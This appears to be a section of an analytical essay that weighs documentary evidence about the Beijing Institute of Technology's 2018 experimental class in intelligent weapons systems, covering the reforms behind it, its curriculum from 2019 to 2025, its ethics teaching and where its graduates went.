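Besides Chen's article, Kania cites a Chinese item published the next day on the site Security Reference, which may have drawn on Chen's. Its headline uses the Latin letters "AI" and calls the class a "course" (课程), whereas BIT's own documents use "intelligent" (智能) and "experimental classes" (实验班) for classes of this kind. A journalist working from BIT's website could have copied the official name, so the different wording weakly suggests that the item was translated from Chen's English report. The evidence is weak because Chinese headline writers often use "AI" for brevity. Every fact about the class in Kania's note is also in Chen's article, so her paper shows only that a specialist found the story credible.

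### The reforms behind the class

BIT's documents provide separate evidence, at least about the system that produced the class. Its application for a national teaching prize, *2022年高等教育（本科）国家级教学成果奖申报书* (2022), traces the reform to a national pilot project on training outstanding people for defence science. BIT dates its work from January 2010 to September 2018, followed by a four-year trial, the length of an undergraduate degree. Under the prize's rules, the end date is the day a reform comes into use, so the finished scheme started a month before the launch at Norinco. BIT does not explain the dates, but they fit a plan for the 2018 entrants to be the first to go through the whole scheme.

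BIT's vice-president, Wang Xiaofeng, discussed the pilot openly with national news outlets in a series of reports from the summer of 2016, which BIT includes in its list of press coverage. According to one headline, training outstanding people for defence faced five big difficulties. According to another, universities should train defence students continuously from one degree to the next. Wang later led the projects behind BIT's 2020 report and the prize application, so he has the strongest claim to be the scheme's author.

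The most important step came in 2017. BIT thought the barriers between the schools that shared its weapons degrees were holding back its teaching. It therefore set up a "special zone" for weapons science that cut across the schools. BIT's 2020 report describes the privileges that came with it:

- The zone had its own admissions quota and could choose its own way of selecting students.
- It did not have to follow the university's existing curriculum framework.
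- Students had two mentors, one inside the university and one outside, and partner companies helped to write the curriculum.
- A separate channel took students into graduate study, and they could earn credits at the partner institutions.

This list includes most of what Chen found in the class brochure. BIT wrote the report in March 2020 to close a government-backed teaching project, so it had an interest in making everything look planned. But the report cites the number of the 2017 Party committee document that created the zone, which makes it unlikely that BIT invented the plan afterwards.

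In its report on undergraduate teaching in 2018, the Beijing Institute of Technology describes a wider reform built around residential colleges and broad-category admissions, under which students enter a general group of subjects and choose a degree later. The weapons class differed because its students knew from the start that they would work on weapons.

### One class or three?

Much of the evidence about the class depends on whether it is the same as the unmanned systems class in BIT's 2019 application and the electromechanical systems class in its 2020 report.

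BIT set up the unmanned systems class to prepare for a new degree in that subject, and says the electromechanical class helped it win approval for the same degree, so the two are very probably one class under two names. The press list also mentions a class numbered 02921801 in the special zone. If the number follows the usual Chinese pattern, this was the first class of the 2018 intake. BIT's prize application refers simply to "the 2018 experimental class", as if there were only one, but the Chinese could also mean "classes".

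The link to Chen's class is a little weaker. The year and subject match, and the new degree was to admit 30 students a year, almost the same number as the class. BIT could have run two small weapons classes that autumn, but then it would be strange that it never mentions the one it launched with such ceremony.

BIT probably chose the name "unmanned systems" because it was more useful for a degree that also had to attract applicants and civilian employers. The embarrassing coverage abroad is unlikely to be why the university dropped the word "weapons". In the same 2020 report, it lists its textbooks on explosives and fuses by title, and it put the new degree in the official weapons category.

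### What was new in 2018

The power to select students separately dates from 2017, so the class may have been its first use. The practice was new for BIT's weapons degrees but common in Chinese higher education. The University of Science and Technology Beijing, for example, has run an experimental class in the sciences since 2007, with 90 students a year.

BIT also wanted similar qualities in students outside the class. The anonymous professor had told Chen that the university looked for a willingness to fight, persistence and patriotism. In the prize application, BIT says it wants all its outstanding defence students to take responsibility, dare to take risks, put up with loneliness and be glad to make sacrifices. It adds that these traits determine whom such people will serve. This makes the professor's account more believable but less remarkable, because it seems to describe the university's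 general policy.

The 2017 rules called for two mentors per student. At the University of Science and Technology Beijing, students in the science class have well-known professors as mentors from their first year, and a robotics class there also uses two mentors. BIT's version differed in that one of the mentors came from the arms industry, as one would expect of a weapons degree.

In 2016 Wang was arguing for a continuous path to a PhD, and in 2017 the special zone had its own channel into graduate study. The other university's science class lets the top half of its students apply to go straight on to a doctorate. According to BIT, 90% of all its graduating weapons students in 2022 went on to graduate study, including master's degrees.

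Moving students into a defence laboratory early could have been new. The science class at the other university sends its future doctoral students into research groups only in the fifth semester, the same point as in BIT's 2019 timetable. But the press list includes, among items from 2020 and 2021, a lecture for class 02921801 on its research placement. If that was Chen's class, its formal placement came in the third year, as in the ordinary timetable. The students may have visited laboratories much earlier, but the brochure may also have promised more than BIT delivered.

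The case for something new is strongest on AI. BIT already had graduate students working on target recognition and an undergraduate degree in unmanned aircraft, but it argued in the 2019 application that no existing degree in the field combined vehicles that can travel widely, the payloads they carry, and AI. By 2022 it was calling its new degree the first in the country to bring the weapons category into "new engineering", the education ministry's campaign for degrees in emerging technology. That claim is self-praise from a prize application, but it is narrower and more plausible than Pauwels's claim about a world first.

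Even so, BIT's older weapons students were already doing similar work. On 30 October 2018, a Beijing training scheme recognised a BIT student project to design a five-kilogram weapon mount for a drone. The new class had launched only two days earlier, so the students had not learned to do this there.

### What the degree taught

The new degree incorporated the approach BIT had tried with the experimental class. In its 2019 application, the university defined intelligent unmanned systems as systems that can learn, think and make decisions, and can replace people by completing missions autonomously in complex environments. It gave geological surveys, counter-terrorist rescue and disaster work as examples. But it expected 28 of the first 30 graduates to join state-owned groups in defence-related industries, including ten at Norinco.

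This comes closer to what Russell feared than anything in Chen's article, because it shows that BIT intended to teach autonomy, mostly to future employees of the defence industry. It does not specify whether a person would have to approve an attack, and a drone that plans its own route might still wait for permission to fire. There is therefore still no evidence for Futurism's claim that the students would build weapons that decide when to kill, though the general subject had some basis in fact.

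AI was a small part of the first timetable, despite the class's name. By a rough count, required courses in AI, data mining, the control of groups of machines and intelligent computing made up 10 of the 154.5 credits. Students took these courses in the third and fourth years. Most of the other credits were for mathematics, physics, mechanics, electronics, politics and English.

Beijing Institute of Technology's *2025级智能无人系统技术专业培养方案* (2026), the curriculum for students who entered in 2025, now makes AI the core of the degree and unmanned systems the platform for it.

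| Subject | 2019 plan | 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction to AI | Required, sixth semester | Required, first semester |
| Machine learning | No separate course | Required |
| Navigation and guidance | Optional | Required |
| Target recognition | Optional | Optional |
| Control of groups of machines | Required | No separate course |
| System reliability | Optional course on evaluating systems | Required |

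The required course in reliability addresses Kania's worry about untested weapons, at least a little. The course most relevant to drone swarms, on controlling groups of machines, is no longer a separate subject, though teachers may cover the topic elsewhere. Students can still graduate without studying target recognition, which a weapon needs to find targets on its own.

Ethics gets less coverage. In 2019 BIT wrote that unmanned systems would raise new legal and moral problems and that graduates should be aware of them. The 2025 curriculum requires students to understand and practise engineering ethics, and to feel pride in the weapons industry and dedication to it. Neither timetable has a course with the laws of war in its title. Teachers may cover them in other subjects, such as the compulsory course in military theory, but a student could apparently finish the degree without studying closely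 when a weapon may lawfully be used to attack. This gives some support to Pauwels's concern about what young engineers learn to regard as normal.

The unmanned systems degree otherwise closely resembles the older degree in weapon systems, which BIT still teaches. Beijing Institute of Technology's *2025级武器系统与工程专业培养方案* (2026), the plan for the older degree, begins its graduate requirements with mathematical modelling, mechanics, and sensing and control. The newer degree has the same first three requirements, almost word for word, with "intelligent unmanned systems" in place of "weapon systems". It has also spread to a second school. Beijing Institute of Technology's *2025年北京理工大学本科教育教学改革项目拟立项名单* (2025), a list of proposed teaching projects, includes one for a vehicle version of the degree there.

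### The first graduates

The 2018 students were due to graduate in the summer of 2022. That October, BIT applied for a teaching prize and included a figure labelled as the results of the 2018 experimental class. In the text, BIT says only that its experimental and special classes had achieved notable results, without saying where the students went.

BIT's figures for weapons graduates in general suggest that students from the class may end up in defence. The share of weapons graduates who went to work in the industry rose from 64% in 2010 to 85% in 2018, so BIT was already sending most of them there before anyone could have graduated from the class. BIT's list of student work includes a prize-winning design from 2021 for launching and recovering swarms of fixed-wing drones from a vehicle. The 2018 intake was in its third or fourth year by then and could have taken part, but BIT does not name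 the designers.

In China, a doctorate begun straight after a first degree usually takes about five years, so any of the 31 students who started one in 2022 would finish around 2027. It will take longer to see whether they lead China's work on AI weapons, as BIT had hoped.
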